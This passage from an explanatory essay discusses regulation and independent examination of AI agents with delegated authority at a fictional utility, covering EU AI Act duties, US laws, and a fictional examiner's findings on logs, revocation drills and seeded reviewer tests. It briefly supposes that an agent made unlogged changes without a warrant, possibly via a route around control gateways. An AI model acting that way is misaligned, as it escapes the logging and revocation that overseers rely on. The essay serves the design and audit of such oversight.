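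Some of the newest AI rules apply only to companies that develop models. The fictional company is a deployer, the EU AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

Three articles of that Act, all for "high-risk" systems, bear on delegated authority. Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. According to the text on activeMind.legal, deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. A company whose supplier holds the logs should therefore secure access to them by contract. The six-month minimum is also too short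 for an annual examination, because half the year's logs could be gone when the examiner arrives.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cooley, a law firm, says the main reason for the first delay was that technical standards were late. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the fictional company were in the EU and never significantly changed its switching agent after the deadline, Article 26 might never apply to it. The company's lawyers would have to judge whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

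The list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the 2026 regulation, a component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Systems that serve only efficiency or convenience don't count, provided their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The switching agents would probably qualify, but the payment agents probably wouldn't. Switching accounts for 75 of the company's 2,000 daily actions, so these duties might cover less than 4% of what its agents do.

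New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

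In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for those auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

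| Rule | Who has to act | Reaches a deployer's delegated authority? | Regular outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Articles 12 and 14** | Providers of high-risk systems | Indirectly, through the logs and stop controls they build | Not of the deployer |
| **AI Act, Article 26** | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| **RAISE Act** | Large AI developers | No | No |
| **SB 315** | Large AI developers | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
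| **White House Accord** | Six companies that signed | No | An auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for a result |

The 2026 EU regulation allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order access to AI systems and appoint independent auditors. Cooley explains that the Office's exclusive powers cover systems when the same provider develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. An institution that combines one firm's model with another firm's software would generally answer to a national authority instead.

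Audits of developers can still help a deployer choose a supplier. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes the accord's planned controls as keeping models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways". But an auditor at the model's developer cannot find an old bank password on the fictional company's computers. For a utility in New York, the twice-yearly reports to the Public Service Commission are more relevant because they cover the utility's own use of AI. A utility elsewhere may have to arrange an examination that no law requires.

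### The fictional company's quarterly file

The fictional company has hired an examiner on terms like those the SEC set for Knight's consultant. The file for her first full quarter, also fictional, again covers about 180,000 actions and 5,400 human decisions. Before the quarter began, the company adopted the stricter seeded test, in which its reviewers must catch all 59 planted requests.

| Claim | What the file contains | Verdict | Required repair |
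|---|---|---|---|
| **Warrant** | A live warrant for every logged action, but 9 changes that no log entry explains | Undecided | Establish who or what made the 9 changes, then look for their warrants |
| **Record** | 9 unexplained changes; 50 of 50 withheld entries found; every evidence commitment matches | Not met | Trace each change to a device and a login, and close any route around the gateways |
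| **Revocation** | 19 complete drills; in the other, 7 receipts from 8 gateways and no unauthorised effects | Not met | Repair the silent gateway's connection and repeat the drill unannounced |
| **Human decision** | A named person's prior decision for all 5,400 requests; 52 of 59 seeded tests caught | Not met | Remove the cause of the 7 misses, then run 59 new tests |
| **Fallback** | 72 hours with all 20 agents off, all essential switching done and no urgent payment over 24 hours late | Met | None; hold the next exercise in the storm season |

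The commitments all match, so nobody has altered the entries the company logged. The problem must be in what it never logged. If an employee made all nine changes by hand and forgot the paperwork, the warrant claim could still be true, because it concerns only the agents. If an agent made even one of them without a warrant, the claim is false. The examiner can't tell from the file which of these happened, so she leaves the warrant claim undecided.

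The nine changes could also undermine the other results. If one of them happened during the 72-hour exercise, an agent may still have been running, and the company couldn't claim that its staff had managed alone. The examiner therefore compares the time of each change with the exercise and with the observation period after each drill. In this file none of them overlaps, so the fallback result stands, but only as evidence about a calm week.

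The silent gateway missed the 60-second limit that the company had promised for all gateways. The company might argue that this did no harm because the gateway's 15-minute lease would have run out anyway, but that would be a fair defence only if it had stated a separate limit for unreachable gateways before the quarter. The lease renewal log shows that the same gateway had been losing contact for two hours every week. Until the repeat drill succeeds, the company should stop agents from switching lines through that gateway and let them only propose operations to an engineer.

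The reviewers missed 7 of 59 tests, or about 12%. The company can be 95% confident only that their true miss rate is below about 21%. If 162 of the quarter's 5,400 real requests were bad, a 12% miss rate would have let through about 19. The examiner finds that five of the seven misses were payments to suppliers whose bank details had just changed. More training might help, but a more reliable fix is for the gateway to hold any payment to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The company then needs 59 new tests, because its reviewers know the old ones.

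The examiner shouldn't combine the five verdicts into one grade, because an average would let a good fallback exercise make up for an open route into the payment system. The chief executive should sign a certificate that repeats each claim with its verdict, including the three claims the company didn't meet. Knight's certificate referred only to "processes", and a firm can have processes that don't work.

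### Paperwork, fees, secrets and costs

Knight is a strong example for critics who argue that audits reward paperwork. It had written procedures, periodic reviews and sign-off from senior management, but none of these revealed that its router could trade without limit. Institutions that use AI may be heading toward the same problem. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would instead look for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

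The best reply is to set pass conditions that no document can satisfy. A gateway passes only if it refuses a withdrawn warrant, and an institution with an excellent policy on supplier fraud still fails if it catches none of the planted invoices. The SEC's findings support this approach. A second check of the servers could have found the one that the technician missed, and staff could have fixed the fault before trading began if they had acted on the 97 emails. However, these are hindsight judgements about one firm, and they don't show how much real tests reduce losses across an industry.

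Paperwork also has some value. Before Knight's staff could evaluate its controls, they spent considerable time correcting the description of them. The fictional company's examiner would have the same trouble without an accurate list of agents, gateways and warrants.

Better evidence supports the concern about examiners paid by the companies they examine. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had a second team check some of their readings.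 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of oversight. But a second examiner could repeat a revocation drill or the matching of a sample of records, as the second team repeated a pollution reading. Several utilities could pay into a common fund and let their regulator assign the examiners. Where that isn't possible, the SEC's terms for Knight's consultant are the next best arrangement, because the firm pays but can't choose the consultant alone or see the report first.

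Disclosure can help attackers. Publishing that a gateway at a particular substation doesn't receive revocations would show an intruder where to use a stolen warrant. As with live warrants, the examiner needs that detail but the public doesn't. The company could immediately publish the five verdicts and the number of failures, then name the substation after the repair. There are precedents for both steps. The 2026 EU regulation requires the AI Office to publish the main content of its non-compliance decisions while taking account of confidential information. The SEC published its detailed account of Knight's router more than 14 months after the loss.

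The examiner's own files are a risk too, since they would map every gateway and known weakness. She could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only their hashes, so she could later show which versions she saw.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises the SEC's estimate that complying with the market access rule takes an average broker about 160 hours a year, worth about $72,000, plus $20,500 for hardware and software. The total of roughly $92,000 doesn't include an outside examiner's fee, and an average for 500 brokers doesn't show what the smallest can afford.

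Much of the work and expense is also fixed. The fictional company's 59 seeded tests add 1.1% to its reviewers' 5,400 requests, but a small utility with 300 requests a quarter would need the same number of tests, which would add almost 20%. Suppose the fictional company's examiner costs $240,000 a year, or 33 cents for each of its 730,000 actions. If a utility with a tenth of the actions paid half as much, its examiner would cost $1.64 an action, five times the fictional company's rate.

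EU law lets smaller providers of AI systems submit simplified technical documents, but still requires the same level of protection. An examiner could likewise reduce the work without accepting weaker evidence. The small utility could run its 59 tests over a year instead of a quarter, which would add about 5% to its reviewers' work, though it would wait longer for a result. It could also share an examiner and test scripts with its neighbours. If it has only two agents, it needs two revocation drills rather than 20.

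Some institutions still won't be able to afford the evidence. They can use agents for advice and have their own staff carry out the actions, but they will give up some of the savings that larger competitors get. This puts them at a disadvantage, but a faulty agent can cut off power to a small utility's customers as easily as to a large one's.
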